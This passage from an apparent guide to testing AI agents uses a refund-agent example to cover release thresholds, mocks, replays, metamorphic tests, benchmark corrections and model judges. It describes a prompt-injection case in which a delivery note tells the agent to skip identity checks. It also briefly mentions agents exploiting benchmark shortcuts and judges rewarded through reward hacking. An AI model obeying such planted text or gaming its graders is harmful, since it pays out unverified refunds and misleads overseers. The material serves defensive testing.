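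The release test blocks a version if any task fails at least three of its ten trials. The limit applies to each task separately because a serious decline may affect only one kind of request. If the success rate on one task has fallen to 50%, the test detects it 95% of the time, but it detects a fall to 80% only 32% of the time. Across all 50 tasks, the rule blocks a healthy version about 0.6% of the time.

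Teams can use other checks alongside automated results when deciding whether to release. Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy* requires the team to schedule a "bug bash", a session in which people hunt for faults, at least 72 hours before a major launch. It also requires a check for spikes in tool errors and a review of recurring model evaluations. Huo and colleagues add that the team should have a rollback procedure ready before deploying.

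If the agent verifies identity in all 500 trials of a release test, the true rate of skipped checks could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 refunds a week, that rate would mean six unverified payments a week. Enforcing the rule in code is safer, so that the refund tool pays only after the identity tool has succeeded. A unit test can then confirm on every change that the rule still holds.

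However, the code must cover every way of paying. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, the agent could do similar things by several routes, so a control on one route might not cover another. If the refund agent can also issue store credit, that tool needs the same check.

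### What developers test in practice

Open-source developers concentrate their tests on the lower layers. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) covers 39 frameworks, which are reusable libraries for building agents, and 439 applications built with them. The researchers extracted 15,964 test functions from the frameworks and 110,891 from the applications. They then read random samples of 377 and 382, and sorted them by testing pattern and by the part of the agent under test. The table shows the ten patterns they found. The columns add up to more than 100% because one test can use several patterns.

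| Pattern | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based testing | Checks a stated condition, such as an exact value | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterized testing | Repeats one test with many inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative test | Checks that bad input causes the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Replaces a component with a stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% |
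| Membership testing | Checks that the output contains an expected item | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks which calls a stand-in received | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot testing | Compares output with a stored copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range analysis | Checks that a number is within limits | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Fixes settings such as temperature | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval | Uses a library of that name to grade output with a judge | 0.0% | 1.1% |

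Of the ten testing methods, only hyperparameter control and DeepEval are new with agents. The other eight were already common in ordinary software or machine learning, though agent developers use some of them more. For example, they make more use of parameterized tests, which account for about 9% of tests in ordinary software.

Most tests cover deterministic parts. Tests of tools, parsers and similar resources make up 29.7% of framework tests and about 39% of application tests. Adding tests of workflows, logs and other outputs, and limits such as timeouts brings the totals to 65% and 75.6%, respectively. Tests of the language model itself account for about 5% in both groups, compared with 24–30% in earlier machine-learning projects. About 1% of tests cover prompts.

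The pyramid recommends a large share of tests for deterministic code, so that share isn't a fault in itself. The figure for prompts is more worrying, because a prompt holds many of an agent's rules and can stop working when a provider updates the model. However, 1% of these samples is only about four tests, so the exact share is uncertain. Hasan and colleagues also counted only Python functions that followed the usual naming rules for unit tests, so they could have missed projects that test prompts in full runs and keep those tests elsewhere.

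Dai and colleagues' results suggest that many projects have such tests, but far from all. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of projects, and benchmarks, evaluations or simulated attacks in 49.7%. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker puts new instructions in text the agent reads, like an email. These figures show that the tests exist, but not whether they work or whether anyone runs them regularly.

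### Whether layers catch one another's misses

Anthropic compares its combination of methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer misses some failures but another layer can catch them. This works only if the layers miss different failures, and Anthropic gives no figures on how often its layers miss the same one.

Suppose two layers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both layers miss 4%. More generally, if each layer has a miss rate p and the correlation between their misses is r, the share of faults that both miss is

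p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 12%. With a correlation of 1 it is 20%, and the second layer adds nothing.

A shared judge can create such a correlation. The refund team might use the same judge and instructions in its nightly runs, release test and live monitoring. If that judge accepts "your refund is on its way" as proof of payment, all three checks will miss cases where the refund was never paid. If the provider replaces the judge, all three scores may move together, and the team could take their agreement as confirmation that the agent has changed.

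Shared data has a similar effect. The nightly and release runs in the schedule above use the same 50 tasks, so the release run measures the same behaviour more precisely but covers almost nothing new. If none of those tasks involves a gift card, neither run will reveal a fault in gift-card refunds. If both runs use a simulated customer who volunteers her details too early, both test the identity check less strictly.

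Some faults are also hard for every layer to catch, even when the layers share nothing. If half of all faults are obvious and never missed, and each of two layers independently misses 40% of the rest, each layer's overall miss rate is still 20%. But 8% of faults get past both, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates.

The survey by Hasan and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that frameworks and applications share gaps in testing. Both concentrate their tests on the same four groups of components and rarely test prompts, so an application developer can't rely on the framework's tests to cover prompts. For 69% of components, however, they use distinctly different testing patterns, with frameworks aiming for general robustness and applications for correct results in particular cases.

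For the refund agent, the most independent checks use different evidence. A database query finds a missing payment whatever the judge's verdict. Human review is also independent of the judge if the team picks transcripts at random, but not if reviewers read only the conversations the judge flagged. Live conversations can include gift-card orders, which the team's tasks lack.

A team can measure how often layers miss the same faults by planting some, such as deleting the identity instruction or making the payment tool fail silently, and recording which layers detect each one. If two layers each miss 5 of 20 planted faults, and their misses are independent, they should share about one miss. Four or five shared misses would suggest a common cause, and the judge and the task set are the first places to look.

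## Replacing the model with a mock

A mock model returns prepared replies in place of the language model. It accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, so the harness can run unchanged. In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), every model has a "generate" method that takes the conversation and the available tools and returns a reply object. UK AISI's *Model APIs* describes this interface, and any code that follows it can stand in for a model. A reply may contain text or a request to call a tool, and the harness handles a mock's request to issue a refund the same way it handles one from a real model.

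Testers also use other stand-ins, which leave different parts of the agent's behaviour open:

| Stand-in | What it replaces | What decides whether to request a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Mock model | The agent's language model | The tester's script or a recording |
| Mocked tool | A tool or the service behind it | The real model |
| Simulated user | The customer | The real model |
| Cheaper real model | The agent's language model | A different real model |

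Temporal, a company that makes software for long-running processes, includes both a "FakeModel" and a "MockTool" in one test module. Whether a test replaces the model or only the tools affects how repeatable it is. The mixed results in *Building an internal agent* came from tests with mocked tools and a real model, and the post attributes much of the variation to careless prompts and careless mock results.

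A cheaper model reduces costs, but its output also varies and it makes its own mistakes. The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests that run in Inspect, recommends Inspect's mock for automated tests and a fast, cheap model such as GPT-5 nano for trying out an evaluation by hand.

### Scripted, computed and recorded replies

The simplest mock returns replies from a fixed list. Temporal's FakeModel starts again from the first reply when the list runs out, so a harness that makes one call too many gets a plausible reply instead of an error. The test should therefore also check the number of calls.

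Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, can produce the script automatically. Pydantic's *Unit testing* describes a "TestModel" that calls all the agent's tools and then returns an answer. It doesn't read the prompt, so it fills in the tools' arguments with fixed values. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in London on 28 November 2024, but TestModel requests the weather in "a" on 1 January 2024. Because that date is in the past, the test runs the historic weather code but not the forecast code. A refund test could have the same gap if the automatic amount were too small to reach the $100 limit.

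A mock can also compute each reply with a function that the tester writes, which Pydantic AI calls a "FunctionModel". In the guide, the function copies a date from the user's message into the tool call, so a question about 2032 does reach the forecast code. Genkit, another library for AI applications, describes a mock in *Function mockModel* that also keeps the requests it receives. A test can then check what the harness sent to the model, including whether the instruction to verify identity is still in the prompt. This would catch a deleted instruction, but not one that the real model ignores.

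The third kind plays back replies recorded from a real run. *Good to Go* (2026) traces record and replay to debugging tools and to tests of web services, where stored responses are called "cassettes". A recording can contain details that a tester wouldn't think to write, such as an apology before a tool call, but it covers only what happened in that run. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents with a mode that reruns the agent's program using the recorded model and tool results. It does not guarantee that a hosted model would give the same replies again, because the provider may have since changed the model.

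A changed agent may also make a request that the recording doesn't contain. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that such a test needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. For the refund agent, the safest rule is to fail the test, because returning the closest recorded reply could hide the change.

### A test of the refund limit

The following test checks whether the harness enforces the $100 limit when the model requests $500:

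```
test "harness blocks a $500 refund":
    shop     = test database with order 1042
               (price $500, customer's identity verified)
    payments = fake payment service that records calls
    model    = mock with two replies:
               1. call issue_refund(order 1042, amount 500)
               2. "I can't issue this refund myself."

    run the agent on "Please refund order 1042."

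    assert payments received no calls
    assert shop contains no refund for order 1042
    assert the second request to model contains
           "above the $100 limit"
```

The order cost $500 and the customer has proved her identity, so the limit is the only reason to refuse. The last assertion checks that the harness gave this reason to the model. Without this assertion, the test would also pass if the program failed to recognise the tool's name. The team also needs a second test in which a $60 refund succeeds, because a harness that blocked every refund would pass the first.

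If the test passes, the harness blocks this request in this situation. One run is enough as long as the check is ordinary deterministic code. But the test doesn't measure how often the real model would request $500, because the tester wrote the mock to request it every time.

The rate of excessive payments is the rate at which the model requests them multiplied by the share of those requests that the harness allows. Suppose the real model requests an excessive payment in 2% of 1,000 conversations a week. The shop would make 20 excessive payments a week with no limit in the code, and none with a limit that always works, whatever the model's rate. The 2% still matters because each of those 20 customers may get a confusing answer or have to wait for a member of staff. Only repeated trials with the real model can measure that rate.

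### What has to run for real

The test replaces the payment service but leaves the refund tool's own code in place, because that code contains the limit. An experiment in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) shows the effect of replacing the tool as well. The paper's system records each model call, tool call and routing decision. During replay, the developer chooses which steps come from the recording and which run again with new code.

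Chawla and Koul built six small incidents in which an agent does something unsafe. In one, the agent uses the order number as the refund amount, and the fix is a cap on refunds. They measured how well the tests protected each fix by making small changes to the fixed code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Each changed copy is called a mutant, and a test "kills" it if the test's verdict changes.

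When every step came from the recording, the tests killed none of the 192 mutants. The tool never ran, so the tests returned the recorded unsafe result even when the fix was correct. When the tool ran on the recorded model request, the tests killed 51 mutants. None of the 141 surviving mutants let the recorded unsafe action through. The recorded inputs made it impossible to detect 110 of them, and the other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label.

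The undetectable mutants show how little one recording covers. The code rejects a $500 request whether it blocks amounts above $100 or amounts of $100 and above. To tell these rules apart, the team needs a test at exactly $100.

The tests are fast enough to run on every code change, since all six took 3.6 milliseconds in total. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models throughout. The experiment is good evidence that the tests have to run the real guard, but it doesn't show how many faults the method would find in a live agent.

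### Structural testing at BMW and Amazon Web Services

Functional testing checks only a system's inputs and outputs, while structural testing also checks the steps in between. Kohl and colleagues use mocks and recorded runs for structural testing. Their record, called a trace, covers one turn of the conversation and has a separate entry for each model call, tool call and use of memory. Assertions compare these entries with the expected steps.

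The first of the two case studies is a prototype agent that helps drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the trace must show that the agent looked up the customer's record and called the update tool with that number. Because the assertions check tool calls rather than wording, testers can run the same test in another language by translating the customer's message.

Another test combines a mock with the real model. The mock supplies the greeting and the check of the vehicle, and the real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres. The trace must then show a booking with the correct appointment number and reason. Because the opening is scripted, testers don't have to steer the real model into the right situation. Results can still vary after the handover, so the test needs repeated trials. Inspect allows a similar combination through a filter that can return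 a prepared reply instead of calling the model, as documented in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*.

The second case study is an agent that helps engineers find the cause of cloud failures. One test checks that it reads the system's architecture before the logs, because several services produce similar error messages. Another uses mocked tools to simulate the removal of a network access rule and checks whether the agent identifies this as the cause. Reproducing this fault in a real account would take longer.

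Kohl and colleagues report that developers could trace failures faster and write tests quickly, but give no measurements of either. They acknowledge that their evaluation is qualitative and that stronger evidence would require a large study comparing development with and without structural tests. The case studies show that the method is practical, but they don't establish how many more faults it catches than other tests.

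### How much model-dependent code the tests reach

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the existing tests of ten widely used open-source agents, including the programming agents OpenHands and Aider and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. It focused on model-dependent harness code, which is code that uses a value from a model's reply or runs only because of such a value. In the refund agent, this includes the code that reads the amount from a tool call, compares it with $100 and decides whether to pay. Code that connects to the database at startup is not model-dependent.

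On average, this code made up 22% of the lines in the ten projects but 32% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at a decision. Its line coverage, the share of lines that tests run, was 44%, slightly below the 49% for the projects as a whole.

Line coverage can overstate how well tests protect the code, because a test may run a line without checking its effect. The mutation score, which is the share of mutants that the tests kill, is a stricter measure. It averaged 34% for model-dependent code. About 38% of mutants were in places that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests ran, but no assertion detected the change.

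Individual agents varied widely around these averages. RD-Agent, which automates data-science research, had line coverage of 5% and a mutation score of 4%, while the programming agent Kimi Code had 93% and 71%. Coverage also depended on what the code does. Xiong and colleagues examined 700 decisions in model-dependent code and found that tests exercised every outcome for only 26% of them. This figure was 50% for explicit policy checks but 18% for error recovery. If the refund agent follows this pattern, its tests are more likely to cover the $100 limit than the code that handles a payment timeout mid-conversation.

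All ten projects use mocks extensively, so a lack of mocks doesn't explain the gaps. Xiong and colleagues instead point to what they call agent-harness contracts, the conditions that real messages between components always meet. For example, a refund request must include an order number, and a tool's result must refer to the call that produced it. A mock that breaks these rules may cause an error before the test reaches the code it should check. Kimi Code has reusable functions that build valid replies for common situations, while OpenClaw's developers improvise more when setting up each test. Comparing two projects is weak evidence by itself, especially since OpenClaw still had the third-highest scores of the ten.

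The researchers' test generator, HarnessTester, provides stronger evidence. It uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code that existing tests don't reach. It gives the model instructions about contracts and lets it look up the definitions it needs to build a valid mock. After two hours per project, HarnessTester had raised line coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points, about twice the gain of a version without the contract support. Of 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had missed, HarnessTester detected 43, the version without contract support detected 15, and the best general-purpose generators detected 2.

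In the latest releases of the agents, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of the 88, and another 11 were in a project that no longer accepted reports. The model calls cost $82 in total, though people also had to inspect every failed test to separate real bugs from mistakes in the tests.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving a history of the agent's actions, but it missed any secret inside a list within another list. A test can expose this only with a mock action that contains a nested list and is valid enough to pass through several components. Neither the version without contract support nor the strongest general-purpose generator for Python found the bug.

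HarnessTester missed 83% of the past bugs, even though the researchers specified which functions contained them. A harness can therefore pass all its generated tests and still have many faults.

### Stale recordings and wrong guesses

The main objection to mocks is that the real model may behave differently from the mock. Recorded replies become outdated as providers replace models. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, DeepSeek retired the model name "deepseek-v4-flash" on 10 September 2026 and now answers requests under that name with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. Replies recorded under that name in August therefore came from the older model.

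Scripted replies have a different weakness, since they depend on the tester's guesses about what the model will send. The test above assumes that the model sends the amount as the number 500, but a real model might send the text "$500". In JavaScript, "$500" > 100 is false because the text can't be converted to a number, so a limit written that way wouldn't block the request, and the test would still pass.

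This problem may grow as AI writes more tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. The study didn't assess whether those mocks were harmful, but a team should check that its coding agent's tests don't mock the code they are meant to test.

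Teams can refresh recordings whenever they change the prompt, the tools or the model. Someone should review the differences before accepting them, because a new recording may include a new fault, such as a skipped identity check. But old recordings of dangerous requests are worth keeping. The harness should block a $500 refund whichever model requests it, so a recording of that request remains a useful test even if the current model never makes the same mistake. It needs an update only if the format of tool calls changes.

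Contract checks can catch some outdated or badly written mocks. The team can run every mock reply through the same format check that it applies to real replies, which would reject a refund request with no order number. Seven of HarnessTester's 50 apparent detections of past bugs were false alarms, and one of these came from a mock tool call that lacked a required field. Chawla and Koul's system also stops the test with an error if the agent calls a replayed step more or fewer times than in the recording, so the team knows to record it again. But this check doesn't detect a change in order. If both steps were replayed, an agent that paid before verifying identity would make the same number of calls, so the test needs a separate assertion about the order.

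Neither method can reveal a kind of reply that nobody has recorded or imagined, so the team also needs some runs with the real model. In addition to the automated tests, Inspect Evals asks contributors to run a changed evaluation on a few samples, and its example command sets a limit of ten. Ten runs can expose a harness that fails on most real replies, but they often miss rarer problems. If the model writes the amount as text in 5% of conversations, ten independent runs have a 60% chance of missing it. The 240 nightly trials in the refund team's schedule would almost certainly include such a reply if most of them involve a refund. The team can then save the reply as a recording and test the harness against it on every code change.

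## Edge cases and adversarial examples under version control

A test suite doesn't show how an agent handles requests missing from its tasks, and rare requests often cause problems. An edge case is a legitimate but unusual input, such as a request to return a $100 coat on the last day of a 30-day return period when the refund limit is $100. The agent should refund the customer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make the agent fail, such as a delivery note containing an instruction to skip the identity check. The agent should treat the note as information about a parcel and still check the customer's identity.

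Edge cases and attacks also differ in whether the agent's mistakes make them more frequent. If one customer in a thousand returns something on the last day allowed, that share will stay about the same when the agent gets it wrong, but an attacker who finds a sentence that works will use it again.

### Where cases come from

Anthropic advises teams to start with the checks developers already do by hand. Teams can then turn bug reports and support tickets into tests, beginning with those that affect users most. These cases are realistic, but they cover only failures that someone noticed and reported.

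An expert can find further cases by reading the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, did this for the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. Cao asked whether each clause covers the situation, settles borderline cases and fits with the other clauses, and whether it relies on anything unstated. Cao found 17 gaps this way before looking at any runs, and later traced failures in runs to five of them. The refund policy has a similar gap, because a $100 limit doesn't settle whether the agent may pay $60 twice on one $120 order.

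Teams can also generate variants of a case they already have. *PolicyBank* (2026) follows each of its customer-service tasks with "sister tasks" that test the same gap in the policy. Variants of the coat case might change the item or move the return to day 29. Variants show whether a fix covers the rule or only the original example, but they form a cluster and are not independent cases. Bhardwaj proposes generating inputs for whatever the suite covers least, such as a tool that no test has called. Huo and colleagues note, however, that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough.

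### Metamorphic tests

A new test case normally needs an expected outcome, but a metamorphic test instead compares the agent's results on two related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines the method by two relations, one between the inputs and one between the outputs. If the first holds, the second should too. For example, if a customer rewords her complaint about a broken kettle without changing its meaning, the agent should issue the same refund. Nobody has to label the inputs, as *LLMORPH* (2026) points out, so a team can use far more data, such as thousands of past conversations.

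Some relations require the result to change. Moving the kettle's delivery date from 10 days ago to 40 days ago should turn a refund into a refusal. Bhardwaj lists several relations for agents. One is that reordering the agent's list of tools shouldn't affect the result. Another is that doing certain tasks twice should have the same effect as doing them once. For the refund agent, this means a customer who repeats a request shouldn't get a second payment.

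The agent's results vary even when the wording stays the same, so one pair of runs can't show whether a change in wording matters. If the agent succeeds in 90% of trials with either wording, the two results differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, even though the wording has no effect. The team needs a baseline from pairs with identical wording. If reworded pairs differ 30% of the time, the wording probably matters, but reliably detecting that gap takes about 195 pairs of each kind. When the team can grade the runs, comparing success rates takes fewer of them. A fall in success from 90% to 75% would produce the same 30% rate of differing pairs, and reliably detecting that fall takes about 97 trials of each wording.

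de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, included such a baseline when they gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems. They applied eight transformations, such as paraphrasing the problem or reordering its facts, and one of the eight left the problem unchanged. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases. But its average score was only 0.514, compared with 0.667 for Hermes-4-70B, which was stable in 50.7%. A model can be consistently wrong, and a refund agent that refused everyone would pass every rewording test. The scores also measured how closely the text of an answer resembled a reference solution, and the problems involved no tools, so the percentages say little about how often an agent would change its actions.

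The largest experiment so far also gave mixed results. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a project that collected 191 relations from 1,024 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. A failed test doesn't point to a line of code, and the cause may lie in a model the developers can't change. The relation itself can also be faulty. For example, changing "my kettle arrived broken" to "my kettle is broken" looks harmless, but it drops the fact that the damage happened before delivery.

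### What a versioned case records

Teams can keep cases in the version control system that already stores every change to their code. The table shows what the refund team might record for the coat.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Coat on last day, version 3 |
| Input | Instructions for the simulated customer: return the coat, and prove your identity if asked |
| Environment state | Date fixed at 30 June; order for $100, delivered 31 May, no earlier refund |
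| Expected outcome | One refund of $100 |
| Grader | A database query, and a check that the identity tool succeeded before the payment |
| Reason for inclusion | In May the agent refused a customer on the last day |
| Change history | Version 2 fixed the date, because the order had expired. Version 3 counts from delivery instead of purchase, after the returns manager clarified the policy |

Recording why a test case was added helps later developers decide whether it is safe to delete. The expected outcome needs exact definitions, even for something as simple as an amount. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested methods for checking past τ-bench conversations against written rules, one of which concerned amounts over $100. The researchers had to specify which sums count, such as stated payments and the prices of returned items. By that definition, 79 of 300 conversations exceeded $100. The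 researchers corrected these answers without looking at any method's predictions, which kept them from favouring one method.

### Comparing scores after the suite changes

Changing the test cases makes old and new scores incomparable. Suppose a refund agent passes 90% of trials. The team adds harder cases and changes the agent, and the score falls to 82%. It then reruns the old agent on the new suite and gets 78%. The harder cases therefore lowered the old agent's score by 12 points, and the new agent did 4 points better than the old one on the same suite, though with 50 tasks that gain could be chance.

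METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, did this on a larger scale. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or ways to cheat. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one would have given a ratio of 25, which matches neither suite.

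METR also changed the software that runs its tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Two models did significantly better with the old program, but METR concluded that the switch accounted for only a small part of the changes in its estimates.

Rerunning an old agent isn't always possible. METR's earlier suite covered 33 models, and some of the 19 that METR later left out were no longer available. A team in that position can still compare scores on the cases that haven't changed. If it has changed only a grader, it can apply the new grader to stored transcripts and outcomes without running the agent again.

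### Correcting faulty tests

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Running the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised the score to 78%. The developers then marked eight answers as correct after checking them by hand and removed one impossible task, which brought it to 95%. Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the earlier harness.

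Some of the grading errors came from how the developers set the accepted range. They ran each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval based on the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, the reference answer was "96.124991…" and the grader rejected "96.12". The impossible task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The developers hadn't noticed these problems earlier because, when they built the benchmark, the best agents scored only about 20%.

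Faulty tests can also make an agent look better than it is. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 15 CORE-Bench tasks and shortcuts in 20, some of which let an agent read the answer from an existing file instead of rerunning the code. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on the corrected version, which has 39 tasks. This score isn't evidence that the agent got worse, because the tasks are different and the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 96%.

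Nadgir and colleagues examined both passes and failures. The procedure in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses a model to look for faulty τ-bench tasks only among failed runs. This can reveal unfair failures but not undeserved passes, so corrections based on it alone can only raise scores. The refund team should also read a random sample of passing transcripts.

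Sometimes an agent fails a test because of a loophole in the policy. In τ²-bench, the airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. Opus 4.5 upgraded the passenger first and then changed the flight. The trial was marked as a failure because the expected outcome was a refusal, although Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the user. Anthropic's model card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5* by thezvi, describes a second loophole, cancelling the flight and booking a new one. The behaviour stopped when the policy made clear that the flight couldn't be changed by any method.

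Cao found that gaps of this kind affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of trials on those seven and 64.5% on the rest, while the success rates of two weaker models were only about 5 percentage points lower on the seven. Cao takes this as evidence that the tasks were ambiguous and not merely hard, since a strong model should do better on hard tasks. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the group includes only tasks with at least one failed run.

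The τ³-bench release revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Under the same clause, one task now accepts the upgrade-then-change route and another requires the agent to refuse it. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, which would also settle future cases. In the shop example, the added sentence could limit total refunds to $100 per order, and the refund tool could enforce that limit. Cao also found two gaps in τ²-bench's retail policy, but neither affected any runs because the tools blocked the disputed actions.

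A single word can make a test unfair. Anthropic reports that some METR tasks told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions, such as Claude, scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal. The coat case would expose the same mistake in the refund suite if a grader accepted only refunds below $100.

### Cases where the agent should not act

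If every case in the suite calls for a refund, an agent that refunds everyone scores 100%. Anthropic faced this problem when it added web search to its Claude app. Its tests included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

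The refund team can pair the coat returned on day 30 with the same coat on day 31, and count the pair as passed only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always refunds then scores 0% instead of 50%, and one that decides by coin toss scores 25%. Pairs that differ in a single fact also show which fact the agent missed.

### Held-out cases, leakage and saturation

Developers improve an agent by studying its failures, so the agent gradually comes to fit those cases. A developer might paste the coat conversation into the prompt as an example of good service. The agent will then probably pass that case, but may still refuse a customer who returns boots on the last day. This is called leakage, which occurs when information about a test reaches the agent through its prompt or the model's training data.

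Held-out cases, which developers don't use while improving the agent, can reveal overfitting to familiar cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes adjusting the harness on a small development set and then measuring performance on a separate, larger test set. Some of METR's tasks are private, so to test open models METR needs a provider that doesn't store the data it receives. If a refund agent passes 92% of 50 familiar cases but only 74% of 50 comparable held-out ones, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Once developers start fixing individual held-out failures, those cases become familiar too, and the team needs new ones.

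CORE-Bench's developers kept a private set of papers to use once agents scored above 80%. Nadgir and colleagues also built a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the main set didn't cover, such as physics and engineering. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on it, which suggests that their high scores on the main set didn't depend on its particular fields.

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents pass nearly every solvable task, so the score no longer separates them. On the corrected CORE-Bench, scores of 94.9% and 97.4% differ by one task. METR warns that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), saturation also makes the results more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by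 up to 20% but had less effect on those of older models.

A saturated suite can still serve as a regression suite. Nadgir and colleagues argue that it can also measure other qualities, such as cost and consistency. They ran five agents five more times each and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the refund agent showed a similar result, that would be a reason not to let it use its own confidence to decide when to hand a customer to staff.

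### Testing resistance to attacks

A prompt-injection test checks whether text from an untrusted source changes what the agent does. The refund team can run the same conversation with an ordinary delivery note and with the planted one, then compare the tool calls and the database. The agent passes if it verifies the customer's identity before paying, makes no extra payment and still handles the genuine request. Without the last condition, an agent that ended the conversation whenever a note looked odd would pass. A harmless note asking the courier to ignore the doorbell is a useful paired case for catching such an agent.

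A high success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If the agent resists an attack in 99% of trials, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is the attacker's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The test results also cover only the attacks the suite includes, and Huo and colleagues note that such inputs are hard to construct systematically. These limits are another reason to use code to enforce rules about money.

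Few of the 157 open-source agent projects that Dai and colleagues examined have tests of this kind. Each had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026.

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests, such as blocking a forbidden website | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

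Some of the attack tests run without a model. One project checks that its code places fixed instructions before text from files and users, and that it rejects malformed file paths. Such tests are repeatable and take little compute, but they don't show whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in a file.

These counts cover only what is visible in each repository. A project in the 5.1% may have a single weak test, and one outside it may keep its attack tests private so that attackers can't study them. Closed-source agents may differ, and a large share of the sample is programming and browser agents. The figures are therefore better evidence of what open-source developers publish than of how well their agents resist attacks.

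## Writing assertions that a model grades

A database query can show that the agent refunded the coat, and the transcript can show that the identity tool ran first. Neither check can show whether the agent explained its decision properly, because a good explanation can be worded in many ways. Teams test such qualities with model-graded assertions, which are statements about a transcript or outcome that a judge model scores or marks as true or false.

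A code check applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same verdict on the same record every time. A judge interprets the assertion, so it can accept wording that nobody anticipated, but it can also misread the assertion. Human raters can interpret assertions too, but they cost more, so teams mostly use them to check the judge. A reward model also scores text, but its scores are used to train another model, whereas an assertion in a test suite leaves the agent unchanged. The same judge and rubric (a written set of criteria) can be used for both training and testing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and showed how judges come to credit work that doesn't meet the criteria.

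### Forms of assertion

The simplest assertion is a yes-or-no statement, such as "the agent told the customer why it refused". With a rubric, the judge scores the explanation on a scale, perhaps from 1 to 5, with a description of each level. The judge can check whether the agent's reply is consistent with a correct reference answer, such as "returns close 30 days after delivery". It can also choose the better of two replies.

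According to its guide *LLM as a Judge*, the open-source testing tool Promptfoo has a separate assertion type for each of these forms, except that rubric scores and yes-or-no statements share one. When the judge chooses between outputs, the winner passes and the rest fail. This is useful for comparing two prompts but unsuitable for deciding on a release, because one output passes even if all of them are bad.

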